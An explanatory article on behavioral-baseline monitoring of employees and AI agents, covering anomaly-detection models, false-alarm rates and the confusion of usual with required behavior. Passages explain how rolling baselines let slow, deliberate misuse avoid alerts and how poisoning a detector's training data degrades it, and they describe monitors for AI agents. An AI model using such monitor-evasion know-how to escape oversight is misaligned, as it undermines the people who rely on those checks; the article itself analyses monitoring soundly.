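# When Automated Monitoring Treats Departures from Past Behavior as Violations

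## What is a behavioral baseline, and when does departing from it become a violation?

A behavioral baseline is a statistical summary of logged past behavior that an institution uses to judge new behavior. The idea comes from computer security. The US standards agency NIST defines baselining as monitoring resources to find their "typical utilization patterns", so that significant deviations stand out. Security companies later built products that do this for individual people. IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?* describes software that models how each user normally behaves on a network and alerts the security team when someone behaves differently. Employers use such software to look for data theft and hijacked accounts. Banks similarly look for odd payments, and welfare agencies compare what claimants report with the pattern the agency expects.

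A deviation is new behavior that differs from the baseline by more than a set threshold. A violation is a breach of a rule, and a baseline contains no rules. This matches the distinction between a descriptive norm, which is what people usually do, and a prescriptive norm, which is what others require or expect them to do, with disapproval or a penalty if they don't. In an office where nearly everyone leaves at five, leaving at five is a descriptive norm, and nobody gets into trouble for staying until seven. Locking one's screen may be a prescriptive norm in that office even if half the staff forget. A baseline computed from a log of the staff's behavior would show both leaving at five and leaving screens unlocked as normal.

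A person can therefore deviate from a baseline without breaking a rule, or the reverse. IBM gives an example of each. An employee who moves a large amount of sensitive data between two cloud services, as part of a migration the company has approved, may set off a false alarm, which is an alert on behavior that breaks no rule. In the opposite case, a vendor simulates the same data breach at repeated sales demonstrations until its own software classes the breach as normal and stops raising alerts.

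AI agents that learn norms by observing people have a version of this problem, because it is much easier to observe what people usually do than whether they believe they have a duty to do it.

### From log to penalty

Petra is a hypothetical purchasing clerk whose employer uses Sentinel, a security-monitoring product that Microsoft documents in some detail. It analyzes logs of her successful and failed sign-ins, each new program that starts on her Windows computer, and any changes she makes to user groups.

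The software builds a new baseline from these logs each time, and how far back it looks depends on the comparison. It looks back 90 days to check whether Petra is connecting from a country for the first time, and 30 days to check whether she is using a new device. For a file or other resource, it looks back 180 days to check whether she has opened it before, but only ten days to check whether she opens it commonly. A folder that she opens at the end of every quarter is therefore not new to her, but it will usually look uncommon. Other fields compare her with her peers and with the whole organization.

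Petra is visiting her sister abroad on a Sunday evening. Auditors arrive at her office the next day, so she signs in on the replacement laptop that IT gave her on Friday and opens forty supplier contracts. She has not signed in from that country or on that laptop before, and she has not opened the contracts for weeks, but nothing in the staff handbook forbids any of this.

Sentinel gives each activity an anomaly score from 0 (benign) to 10 (highly anomalous), and someone has to choose the threshold at which staff take notice. Many products add up unusual acts over time. According to IBM, each unusual act raises the user's risk score, riskier acts raise it more, and the security team receives an alert once the total passes a set level. These products work this way because people often have legitimate reasons for unusual behavior, such as sharing data with a new supplier.

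An analyst then has to review the alert. In Microsoft Purview, which looks for risky behavior by employees, analysts confirm or dismiss each one. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes a dashboard figure called "policy alert effectiveness", which is the number of confirmed alerts divided by all confirmed and dismissed alerts over the past year. A confirmed alert is one that led to a case, so the figure measures how often analysts found an alert worth pursuing, not how often an employee did wrong.

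So far, only the analyst has had to do anything, which is to spend time reviewing Petra's Sunday session. The log and the baseline describe her behavior, and the threshold reflects a decision about how large a difference deserves attention. The threshold doesn't affect her as long as it only determines how the analyst spends time. The baseline becomes a requirement when the employer makes Petra answer for the difference itself, for instance when her manager requires her to justify the Sunday session or the personnel department enters a warning for "out-of-pattern access". From then on, she has a reason to keep to her own averages, and her record works as a prescriptive norm that nobody wrote down or announced. If the response is automatic, the requirement exists earlier, because an administrator set the system to block accounts at a certain score months before Petra signed in.

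### Four kinds of standard

"Normal behavior" can mean several things, and anyone who wants to contest an alert needs to know which one the system used.

| Standard | What the system compares new behavior with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal baseline | The person's own history | A user signs in from a city and a browser that are new for that user |
| Peer baseline | People the system groups as similar | A buyer emails far more files to outsiders than other buyers do |
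| Imputed baseline | A pattern the system assumes without having observed it | A welfare agency assumes that a claimant's yearly income arrived in equal parts |
| Fixed limit | A threshold set by rule | Any account that downloads more than 30 files in a day |

The imputed baseline is only loosely a baseline, because it isn't drawn from the person's logged behavior. The table includes it because institutions use it just as they use the others. Each standard can be answered differently. Petra can answer a personal baseline by saying that her circumstances changed, and a peer baseline by saying that her job differs from her colleagues' jobs. Someone judged against an imputed baseline can say that the pattern was never true of them. None of these replies helps against a fixed limit, where the only questions are whether the person crossed it and whether it is sensible.

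Official guidance uses "atypical usage" for both departures from a person's own baseline and breaches of a fixed limit. CSF Tools' *AC-2(12): Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage* reproduces a control from NIST's catalogue of security controls. The control's examples are access at times or from places that do not fit "the normal usage patterns of individuals", which is a personal baseline. STIG Viewer's *The operating system must monitor for atypical usage of operating system accounts* (2013), from a guide for the Red Hat operating system, gives the example of accounts that log in after hours or on weekends, which is a fixed limit. A technician who works nights would set off an after-hours alert on every shift, but would set off an alert based on their own history only when they worked a day shift.

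The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes security controls, calls in *16.13* for an alert when users deviate from normal login behavior in time of day, workstation location or duration, but doesn't specify whose behavior sets the norm. The two metrics for *16.13* count how many machines the monitoring covers and how many monitoring systems are configured correctly, but not how many alerts were correct.

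Commercial products often combine the standards under one heading. According to Microsoft's documentation, a Purview administrator can set fixed levels, such as 10, 20 and 30 file events a day for low, medium and high impact on a risk score. The administrator can also have the software raise the score when activity exceeds what is usual for that user. Another feature totals everything a user has sent out of the organization in 30 days and compares it with organization or peer norms. Microsoft gives the example of a salesperson, who is likely to send more email to outsiders than the organization's average but a normal amount for a salesperson. The choice of comparison group can therefore determine whether this person looks suspicious. Microsoft says the feature compares users with the whole organization by default. Any peer groups it uses are based on shared job titles, the organization chart,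 or the document sites people have in common.

Purview can recommend thresholds based on the previous ten days of activity across the organization. A threshold that an administrator accepts looks like a fixed limit but is based on colleagues' past behavior, so this option falls between two rows of the table.

Similar alerts can use different standards, as two of Microsoft's alerts for suspicious travel show. The "impossible travel" alert fires when activity on one account comes from two distant places in less time than the journey takes. This is essentially a fixed limit based on travel time, and it requires no knowledge of the user's habits. The "atypical travel" alert also depends on whether a place is unusual for this user, so it first needs a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes sooner. It excludes places that other people in the organization regularly use, which adds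 a comparison with peers to a mostly personal baseline.

### Clue, presumption, offence

An institution can treat a deviation as a clue, a presumption or an offence. A clue gives the institution a reason to investigate. A presumption gives it a reason to demand an explanation, and the person bears the consequences if the explanation fails. If the deviation is treated as an offence, it is enough on its own to justify a penalty. The alert itself does not determine which treatment applies.

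The company could treat Petra's Sunday activity in any of these ways. It is treated as a clue if the analyst checks the calendar, finds the audit and dismisses the alert, in which case Petra may never hear of it. It is treated as a presumption if the company suspends her access on Monday morning until she explains herself. It is treated as an offence if the company gives her a written warning for departing from her usual pattern. The audit is then no defence, because it explains the departure but doesn't change the fact that she departed from the pattern.

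Much of the guidance on workplace monitoring treats unusual behavior as a clue. In an example from Texas A&M University's *Insider Risk Management*, a user suddenly downloads ten times their normal volume of files, which triggers an investigation. Microsoft's *Tutorial* for Sentinel also recommends searching user activity for leads, and then suggests capturing "non-routine actions" to find "potentially non-compliance practices". The word "potentially" means that a non-routine action is still only a clue, but the sentence already associates routine behavior with compliance.

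The same estimate of sign-in risk can lead to different responses. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* explains that the software estimates how likely it is that a sign-in does not come from the account's owner. The customer then decides whether to allow the sign-in, require a second proof of identity, require the user to sign in again, or block access. A benchmark from the Center for Internet Security includes two of these responses as levels of strictness. According to Augmentt's *Template family*, a software vendor's help page, level 1 requires a second proof when the risk is medium or high, and level 2 blocks those sign-ins. With the same evidence, Petra would have to enter a code at one company and would be unable to work at another.

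A block of this kind is meant to stop a thief and doesn't imply that the account's owner did anything wrong, so it is not a penalty in the ordinary sense. It still works like one for the owner, because the deviation alone is enough to lock her out. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* says that blocking "sometimes stops legitimate users from doing what they need to" and recommends asking for a second proof of identity instead.

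A presumption is a greater burden when it is harder to rebut. Entering a code from a phone takes a few seconds, but Microsoft warns that users who never registered a second method are blocked until an administrator lets them back in. For someone without the accepted proof, a presumption can have much the same effect as an offence, and the problem is worse when that proof is a stack of old payslips.

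How an institution treats one deviation can also affect the next. Microsoft says that Purview can raise a user's risk score if the employer resolved an earlier case as a policy violation. If Petra's employer records her Sunday as a violation and has this factor switched on, her next unusual evening will score higher than a colleague's would.

The EU's AI Act also considers how a detected deviation is used. It has an exception for AI systems that detect deviations from earlier decision-making patterns, and a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a teacher's grading pattern as an example. The recital treats the risk as lower when the system is used after a person has completed an assessment and is not meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. The European Commission applies the exception to software that checks the quality of an admissions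 process after people have made their assessments. By that reasoning, a system gets lighter treatment when the deviations it finds serve as clues, and presumably loses it when a deviation alone decides the outcome.

### What a baseline can catch

The argument for baselines is that a written rule can only describe an abuse that somebody has foreseen. In a chapter on intrusion detection, Youman and co-authors contrast misuse detection, which matches activity against known patterns of attack, with anomaly detection, which searches for departures from normal behavior. They write that only anomaly detection can find unknown attacks.

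The best-documented example is a theft of US government email in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, describes how a hacking group with ties to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital tokens that mail servers use to identify users. The servers therefore treated the intruders as valid users. The group read the mail of the Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

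The State Department detected an intrusion into its email in mid-June that Microsoft had not noticed. Department staff had written the alert that caught it, which they named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used a log of every access to mailbox items, available to the department only because it paid for a premium license. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, attributes the detection to an application identifier in the log, a code for the program opening the mail, that did not normally access mailboxes at that agency. Neither CISA nor the FBI knew of any other log that would have revealed the intrusion. After the department reported it, Microsoft found 21 more affected organizations.

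This is strong evidence that baselines can provide clues. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that the activity could have passed for normal, and the alert had produced false alarms before. The department rated this alert as moderate but still investigated it. An automatic penalty would also have applied to the earlier, innocent events. The baseline described which programs usually opened mail across an agency and did not profile any one employee's habits.

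The argument for personal baselines is similar but has less support. IBM, which sells software for this kind of monitoring, gives the hypothetical example of an employee who is authorized to work with sensitive data and transfers a large amount of it to an unknown device. Access rules would not stop the transfer, but comparing it with the employee's usual behavior might.

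## How does a system decide that someone has deviated, and how often is it wrong?

Most software of this kind descends from a method that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning hypothesized that exploiting a weakness in a computer system requires using the system abnormally, so software that tracks normal use should be able to detect the exploitation. But even if all misuse is abnormal, someone who receives an alert still needs to know how likely abnormal use is to be misuse, which depends heavily on how rare misuse is.

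### Denning's model

The model starts from audit records, which are log entries that give the user, the action, the file or program involved, any error, the resources used and the time. From these entries the software builds profiles, each summarizing one kind of activity, such as how often Petra reads supplier contracts. A profile may count events, measure the time between them, or add up a resource such as processor time. A statistical model then determines whether a new value fits the profile, and Denning proposed five such models.

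| Model | A new value is abnormal if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | it passes a fixed limit | More than ten failed passwords in a few minutes |
| Mean and standard deviation | it lies too far from the average of past values | 100 files opened in a day, against a usual 40 |
| Multivariate | two or more measures don't fit together as they usually do | A program that writes far more data than its processor time would suggest |
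| Markov process | it is improbable given the event just before it | A command that the user has never typed after the previous one |
| Time series | it is improbable at that time | A sign-in at 3 a.m. by someone who signs in at nine |

The operational model uses a fixed limit, although Denning assumed that people would choose it by looking at earlier values. In the other four models, the software calculates what counts as normal from the log.

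The mean and standard deviation model is the easiest to follow. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean, and the software flags a new value *x* if

|*x* − mean| > *d* × standard deviation

where an administrator chooses *d*. Denning supported this with Chebyshev's inequality, a theorem that holds whatever the shape of the distribution: at most 1/*d*² of the values can lie more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. With *d* = 4, that is 1/16, or 6.25%.

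The 6.25% is a worst case. If the number of files Petra opens each day followed a bell curve, only about one day in 16,000 would fall outside the limits. Office work tends to come in bursts, so the real figure is probably between the two, but an administrator who sets *d* to 4 won't know what it is. Both figures describe how often a person whose habits haven't changed will cross the limit, not how likely it is that a person who crosses it has done something wrong.

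Computer systems already used access-control tables, which list what each user is authorized to do with each file. Denning's profiles have a similar structure but record what each user has done. Petra may have permission to open all 5,000 contracts in her company's archive, but if she usually opens 40 a day, her profile records the 40. If she opens 500 tomorrow, the software will flag it even though she has broken no access rule.

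Denning knew that many flags would have innocent causes, such as a user changing tasks, learning new skills or making typing mistakes, or a change in the software. The original model therefore treated a deviation as a clue to a possible violation.

### From Denning to current products

The research institute SRI International turned the model into working software called IDES. The first prototype tracked three measures for each user. In *IDES*, Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues (1988) described a much larger version with 36 measures covering users, remote computers and the whole system. They also added a comparison between each user and a group of similar users to catch people who abuse their legitimate privileges, whom earlier work had offered little help in detecting.

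Its successor was NIDES, and Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, set out the whole calculation. Each time a user does something that the computer logs, the software compares the user's last few hundred actions with a profile of behavior over the past few months. It makes a separate comparison for each measure, such as which files the user opens, which terminal they sign in from and how much processor time they take. Each measure gets a score *S*, which is near zero for ordinary behavior and can't exceed 4. A score of 1.96 corresponds to the most unusual 5% of that user's own history. The software then averages the squares of the *n* scores:

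T² = (S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₙ²) / *n*

A large T² means that the user's recent behavior as a whole is unusual. Because T² is an average, someone who is mildly unusual on every measure can score higher than someone who does one extremely strange thing. With 20 measures, one extremely strange action in otherwise ordinary behavior scores 16/20, or 0.8, while an *S* of 1 on every measure scores 1.0. A clerk who has just changed jobs could easily show the second pattern.

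People can also raise their score by doing something less often. If a file usually accounts for 10% of a user's file accesses but recently only 1%, the drop raises the score just as an increase from 1% to 10% would. New behavior has its own category. In one example from Javitz and Valdes, a user tries four commands that are not in the long-term profile within about 200 logged actions. That is 2% of the recent record, compared with an expected 0.1%, so learning a new program can look a lot like an intrusion.

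The software updated each profile daily, and Javitz and Valdes recommended a half-life of 30 days, so that behavior from a month ago counted half as much as behavior from today. They defined a profile as a description of a subject's "normal (i.e., expected)" behavior. In statistics an expected value is an average, but a manager could read "expected" as meaning what Petra is supposed to do.

Two further choices in NIDES affect how its accuracy figures should be interpreted. Security staff were to set the alert threshold partly by how many false alerts they could investigate; Javitz and Valdes gave the example of an average of three a day. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the security team as well as on users' behavior. Javitz and Valdes also had too few real intrusions to test against, so they ran one user's ordinary records through another user's profile, as if the first user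 had been an uninvited "guest" in the second user's account. The detection rate was the share of those records that the software flagged. It measures how well the software can tell two honest employees apart, which is useful for catching someone with a stolen password, but it is weak evidence of how well the software would catch an employee who misuses their own account.

Current products keep most of this structure and add running risk scores. Peer groups, which IDES had in 1988, are now a common feature. Splunk, a security software company, lets analysts exclude behavior they know to be safe. Companies now set baselines for software agents too. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks of data for each agent.

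### Frozen and rolling baselines

Suppose Petra opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and her employer sets *d* to 4. An alert goes off if she opens more than 80 in a day. She then moves to a project that requires 100 files a day.

If the employer computed her baseline once and never updated it, she will set off an alert every working day until the project ends. AWS similarly warns that a baseline frozen when a software agent is deployed "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

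A rolling baseline with a 30-day half-life gives the latest day a weight of about 2.3% and shrinks the weight of everything earlier to match. The limits then change quickly:

| Day on the project | Files opened | Weighted mean before that day | Weighted standard deviation | Limit | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 80 | Yes |
| 2 | 100 | 41.4 | 13.3 | about 95 | Yes |
| 3 | 100 | 42.7 | 15.8 | about 106 | No |
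| 31 | 100 | 70 | 30.8 | about 193 | No |

Petra gets two false alarms before the software treats her new job as normal. That's much better than an alert every day, at least if an analyst dismisses both. If her employer issues a warning for each alert, she has two warnings by Tuesday evening.

The limit rises mainly because the standard deviation does. By the third day her average has barely moved, from 40 to about 43, but two days at 100 have made her daily counts more variable, which widens the range the system allows. After a month the limit is about 193, nearly twice what the project requires. For a while, the baseline is much looser than it was before she changed jobs, and someone who stole her password at that point could open 190 files in a day without triggering this alert.

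This assumes that the flagged days go into the baseline. If the software left them out, the limit would stay at 80 and Petra would again trigger an alert every day. If it includes them, any misuse on those days also becomes part of the baseline. Lunt and colleagues let an administrator roll back a user's profile to remove real violations, so that these wouldn't "contaminate" it. But somebody must first work out which days contained a violation, and the software was supposed to help with that.

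Slow misuse can therefore go undetected. If someone in Petra's original job opened one more file each day than the day before, they would reach 100 a day after 60 days, but by then the limit would have risen to about 160. They would never come close to triggering an alert, and a person who knew how the updating worked could do this deliberately. A frozen baseline would at least flag them once they passed 80 files a day.

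Google's Facade system detects insider threats, meaning harm by people who already have legitimate access. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested how well it works when misuse is mixed into its record of normal behavior. They copied events from a simulated attack into its training data, which it treats as normal work. With up to four copies, the detector still found some of the attack when analysts audited one event in 100,000. With 256 or more copies, it did worse than chance. The detector can therefore work despite a few undiscovered incidents in its training data, but not when the misuse has become common.

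### How often an alert is right

Take an employer with 10,000 people, five of whom are misusing their access. The employer checks everyone once with software that flags 90% of those who are misusing access and 1% of everyone else. On average:

- Of the five who are misusing access, the software flags 4.5.
- Of the 9,995 who aren't, it flags about 100.
- The share of alerts that are right is 4.5 / (4.5 + 100), or about 4%.

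If the software flags Petra, there is a 96% chance she is innocent, even though it catches 90% of misconduct and has a false alarm rate of only 1%. This is because the base rate, the share of monitored cases that are real misconduct, is 0.05%. Innocent cases outnumber guilty ones by about 2,000 to one, so 1% of the innocent cases is far more than 90% of the guilty ones. Banks have the same problem when they screen payments.

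Reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct alerts far more than better detection would. If the software flagged all five, the share would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 31%, and cutting the rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 82%.

The base rate also explains why a detector that does well in testing can do poorly in the workplace. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) includes a hypothetical defense against deceptive interactions that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless cases. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of the defense's interventions are right. If one in 1,000 is, only 8.3% are. Researchers often test on data that contains many attacks, because a test with five in 10,000 would need a lot of data to produce a meaningful result.

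*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is the best-known statement of the problem in computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only two records in 100,000 are part of an intrusion. Even if the software detected every one of them, it would have to keep false alarms to about one per 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At one per 1,000, about 2% would be right, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond.

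Axelsson chose these numbers rather than measuring them, and acknowledged that they were subjective. The conclusion is still fairly robust. With ten times as many intrusions and one false alarm per 1,000 records, about five in six alarms would still be false.

Researchers were slow to recognize this. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) criticized their field for tolerating false alarm rates above 1%, and quoted a team whose method detected 88.1% of attacks with a false alarm rate of "only 4.6%". At those rates, the employer with 10,000 people would flag about 460 innocent employees, and fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

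A false alarm rate also means little without a stated denominator, which could be logged events, people per day, or people per year. Javitz and Valdes noted that NIDES could report either the share of a normal user's records that it flagged or the chance that it would flag a normal user at some point in the day, but at that time they had implemented only the first. The two can differ greatly, because the system assesses a user 1,000 times if they generate 1,000 records in a day. If the software wrongly flags each employee on 1% of days, and each day is independent of the last, about 92% of innocent employees will have at least one alert in a working year of 250 days. In practice the days aren't independent, because people with irregular jobs, such as technicians who work odd shifts, will collect many alerts and people with regular jobs few or none.

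### The gap between unusual and harmful

The 90% detection rate in this calculation is generous. It assumes that nearly everyone who misuses their access looks unusual while doing it.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why security teams rarely used machine learning to detect network intrusions despite years of research. One reason, which they called a semantic gap, is that the software can report that some activity differs from what it has seen before, but the operator wants to know whether it's an attack. That often depends on the site's own policies, which the traffic data doesn't contain. They also pointed out that machine learning works best at recognizing things similar to many examples it has already seen, as a spam filter does. Anomaly detection requires software to recognize attacks without having seen any like them, so it relies on a complete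 enough picture of normal activity.

Whether an alert is a false alarm can depend on a site's policy. Gates and Taylor gave the example of a military site that might consider any peer-to-peer file sharing malicious and a university that might consider it normal, so a detector that flagged it would be right at the military site and wrong at the university. They also doubted that Denning's hypothesis still held for networks, where attackers can make an attack look like ordinary traffic and a lot of harmless traffic is unusual.

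Javitz and Valdes accepted that NIDES, when monitoring individual people, would flag a user who opened unfamiliar directories with full permission and would miss one who routinely exploited an operating system flaw to get administrator privileges. They designed it to run alongside a separate set of rules for detecting known abuses, with the comparison to past behavior as a last resort.

*HBEE* (2026) simulated an organization in which software agents played the employees, one of them a hidden insider threat. It warns that the behavior flagged in the simulation could, in a real company, reflect a medical problem, family circumstances, a change of role or neurodivergence. Some of these are among Denning's innocent causes, but an employee may not want to explain illness or family trouble to a security analyst. The paper recommends using such flags only to decide where a human should investigate.

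### Recent measurements

Companies seldom publish how many of their alerts turn out to be right, so much of the recent evidence comes from artificial data. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), two now outdated language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, examined 385 logs, four of which contained an insider threat. Both models found all four threats, but Sonnet also flagged about 10% of the ordinary logs and GPT-4o about 45%. As a result, on average only 9.4% of Sonnet's alerts and 2.3% of GPT-4o's were right. Software that never raised an alert would have been 99% accurate on the same logs. About 1% of the logs contained a threat, which is some 20 times the rate in the example with 10,000 employees.

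Summary scores can hide a high false alarm rate. F1, a popular one, combines the share of threats found with the share of alerts that are right. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test on an invented company, the models DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both got an F1 of 0.80 for their final verdicts. But DeepSeek had a false alarm rate of 2.1% on baseline activity and escalated three people, while Llama had a rate of 81.3% and escalated 41. An employer who compared only their F1 scores would have no reason to prefer DeepSeek, even though Llama would put most of the staff under review.

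Tests on artificial data probably make detection methods look more accurate than they are. Kantchelian and colleagues criticize CERT, a widely used dataset of simulated employee activity, because its innocent employees behave far more predictably than those they have observed at Google. A method that raises few false alarms on CERT may therefore raise many in a large company. They also note that at 10 million events a day, a false alarm rate of just 0.1% would produce 10,000 alerts daily.

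### Do combined signals and human review solve the problem?

Security teams can reasonably reply that nobody sensible acts on a single measure. They combine several, and then a person reviews the result.

Requiring two signals before sending an alert can make alerts much more accurate if the signals are independent. Suppose five of an employer's 10,000 people are misusing their access, and each signal catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. With one signal, the software would flag four or five of the misusers and about 100 innocent people, so only about 4% of its alerts would be right. With both required, it would flag about four misusers and one innocent person, so about 80% would be right.

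Innocent deviations tend to occur together. Petra's trip to see her sister produced a new country, a new laptop, an unusual hour and rarely used files, all on one Sunday. Counting these as four independent pieces of evidence would badly mislead an analyst. If half of the innocent people who set off one signal also set off the other, the software will flag about 50 of them, and the share of correct alerts will rise only from about 4% to 7.5%. Javitz and Valdes recognized that their T² score did not account for such correlations and suggested a further statistic that would.

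Combining signals works well in simulation. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 people and 26 types of attack. Baselines for people, devices and programs caught 56% of the attacks, with 317 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only ten false alarms a day, they caught 7%. A system that combined these signals with tuned rules caught 63% of the attacks, with about 11 false alarms a day.

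The combined system keeps a risk score *r* for each person or device. A new signal of weight *w* changes the score to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*), so two signals of weight 0.5 give 0.75. The score halves every six hours. Frequent signals count for less, and one that fires 90 times a day has a tenth of its original weight. Tuning also matters. The rules use information such as on-call schedules and device inventories, and the software suppresses rules that keep firing on the same harmless activity. Much of the gain therefore comes from knowing more about people's circumstances, not just from measuring their behavior in more ways.

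Canale describes the positive results as best cases, since the simulation had complete logs and reliable information about who owned what. Real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory had neither, and on these the systems found the simulated attackers' activity only once while staying within the limit of ten false alarms. Tuning also eliminated about two thirds of the detections on new types of attack, which counts against the main argument for baselines, that they can catch abuses nobody has foreseen.

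The most realistic test is at Google, where Facade has run since 2018. For each access to a document, database table or internal site, Facade checks who else has used that resource and who the employee works with, instead of simply comparing employees with their own past. It identifies working relationships from shared meetings, code reviews, managers and budgets. The software is trained to distinguish real accesses from invented ones, which it creates by pairing one employee's access with another employee's working context. An access is then suspicious only if it is rare *for someone in that position*. This should handle Petra's new project much better than a count of files, because her new colleagues would already be using the same contracts. When an employee changes teams, the software updates their context within a day, without retraining.

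To test Facade, Kantchelian and colleagues recruited 15 Google employees to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. In a company with more than 100,000 employees, analysts with time for ten audits a day would have found three or four of the 15. This is more than a hundred times better than auditing people at random, and false alarms affected less than 0.01% of the workforce per day. In its first weeks of operation, Facade also uncovered several real incidents that nobody had suspected.

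Even so, ten audits a day for two weeks is between 100 and 140 audits. If three or four of them found a simulated attacker, between 2% and 4% were correct, unless some of the others concerned real misconduct that the test didn't count. Facade's false alarm rate is 100 times lower than the hypothetical employer's, but its base rate is also much lower, and most of the people it flags for an analyst were still doing their jobs. It also missed 11 or 12 of the 15 simulated attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues say it can't detect an employee who misuses files directly related to their own work, and Google relies on other defenses for that.

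Human review can remove false alarms before they do harm, but it takes time. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of a working security operations center, found that analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At that rate, the 100 false alerts in the example would take between 17 and 33 hours. The center received thousands of raw alerts a day. In a sample of 596, more than half were of a kind that had not occurred before, so the analysts had no earlier case to refer to.

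*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber monitors AI agents that its staff use. One part of the system blocks leaks of passwords and other credentials, and in field data 97.2% of its detections were right. That is far better than 4%, but this part looks for one well-defined thing, and a leaked password is a problem whether or not the leak is unusual. For attacks in general, the evidence comes from a benchmark based on the company's own records. The detector caught 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. That result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of about 1%, the rate in the example with 10,000 people.

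Uber's detector uses the user's instructions to the agent and the agent's own reasoning, rather than a personal baseline, to check whether opening a file made sense for the task. Most employee monitoring lacks this kind of information. Petra's log shows only her sign-ins and file accesses, so an analyst who wants to know why she opened forty contracts on a Sunday has to look at the audit calendar or ask her.

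## Why is usual behavior taken for required behavior, and can that be justified?

Suppose Petra's manager gives her a warning for her Sunday session without finding any rule that she broke. The reasoning behind the warning would be something like this:

1. Petra usually works on weekdays from her own country.
2. On Sunday she worked from abroad.
3. So Petra did wrong.

The first two statements describe what happened, and the third is a judgment. David Hume described this kind of step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morality would start with what is the case and then, without comment, move on to what ought to be. He thought "ought" expressed a new relation, which the writer had to explain and justify.

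The missing premise is that Petra ought to do what she usually does. If that is true, the conclusion follows, but it is hard to believe as a general principle. It would mean that a clerk who always came in ten minutes late did wrong by arriving on time. The manager therefore needs a narrower premise, such as that Petra agreed to keep to her pattern or that other people rely on it. Alternatively, the manager could claim only that people who depart from their patterns have often broken some other rule. That would give some reason to suspect Petra, but it would leave open whether she did anything wrong.

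Some philosophers think Hume's gap can be crossed. John Searle argued in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) that if Jones says "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay. Critics replied that this relies on an unstated assumption that people should keep their promises. But even if Searle was right, his argument starts from an act by which Jones took on an obligation, and Petra's sign-in log records no such act.

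In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a group's habits from its rules. Everyone in a group may drink tea at breakfast without any rule requiring it. When there is a rule, people criticize those who depart from it, they accept the departure as a good reason for doing so, and at least some of them regard the behavior as a standard for the whole group. By this test, warnings like Petra's might eventually create a rule against working from abroad, but they can't show that there was one on the Sunday she did it.

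### The psychology of "normal"

Children often take a group's habits for rules. The psychologists Roberts, Gelman and Ho told participants what two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, typically did, then asked about individuals who didn't fit, such as a Hibble who played with the toys that Glerks usually play with. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children aged 4 to 13 thought it was bad for individuals to differ from their group, although less so as they got older. Adults judged differently. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023), a review of research on how people learn norms, adds that the children gave reasons like "that's not allowed" after hearing only that a kind of music was common in the group.

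In adults the confusion is subtler. In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe argued that people's idea of what is normal is partly descriptive and partly prescriptive. Their participants thought that people watch four hours of television a day on average and that 2.5 hours would be ideal, and the amount they called normal fell between the two. In another experiment, which Heyes describes, adults learned about an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar". They saw stagnars of various lengths and learned how well each worked for hunting, and their idea of a normal stagnar depended on both. The experiment is useful because participants had no earlier opinions about stagnars.

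These results show that ideals affect what people call normal, which is not quite the same as showing that people infer a duty from an average. They do suggest how an alert could mislead a manager. When software reports that Petra's session was "outside normal hours", the finding is purely statistical, but the manager may also take it as criticism.

The largest relevant survey is by Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. It asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviors in each of ten situations, such as laughing in a library or eating on a bus. Participants rated how appropriate each combination was, and some also rated how common it was. Across the 150 combinations, average commonness and average appropriateness correlated at 0.84, so either one predicts about 70% of the variation in the other.

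This association is very strong, but it doesn't show that people judge behavior by how common it is. People may avoid laughing in libraries because they think it's inappropriate, and Eriksson and colleagues say that how common a behavior is and how appropriate people think it is could each influence the other. The commonness ratings are also people's impressions rather than counts of what anyone did.

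Another of their results is better evidence that people disapprove of behavior simply because it is rare. Some behavior, such as reading a newspaper at the movies, bothers people mainly because it seems pointless. People in more individualistic societies judged pointless behavior more harshly, but this difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for how common the behavior was. A possible explanation is that people in these societies rely less on traditional authorities and so pay more attention to what others do. The analysis was exploratory and the effects were small.

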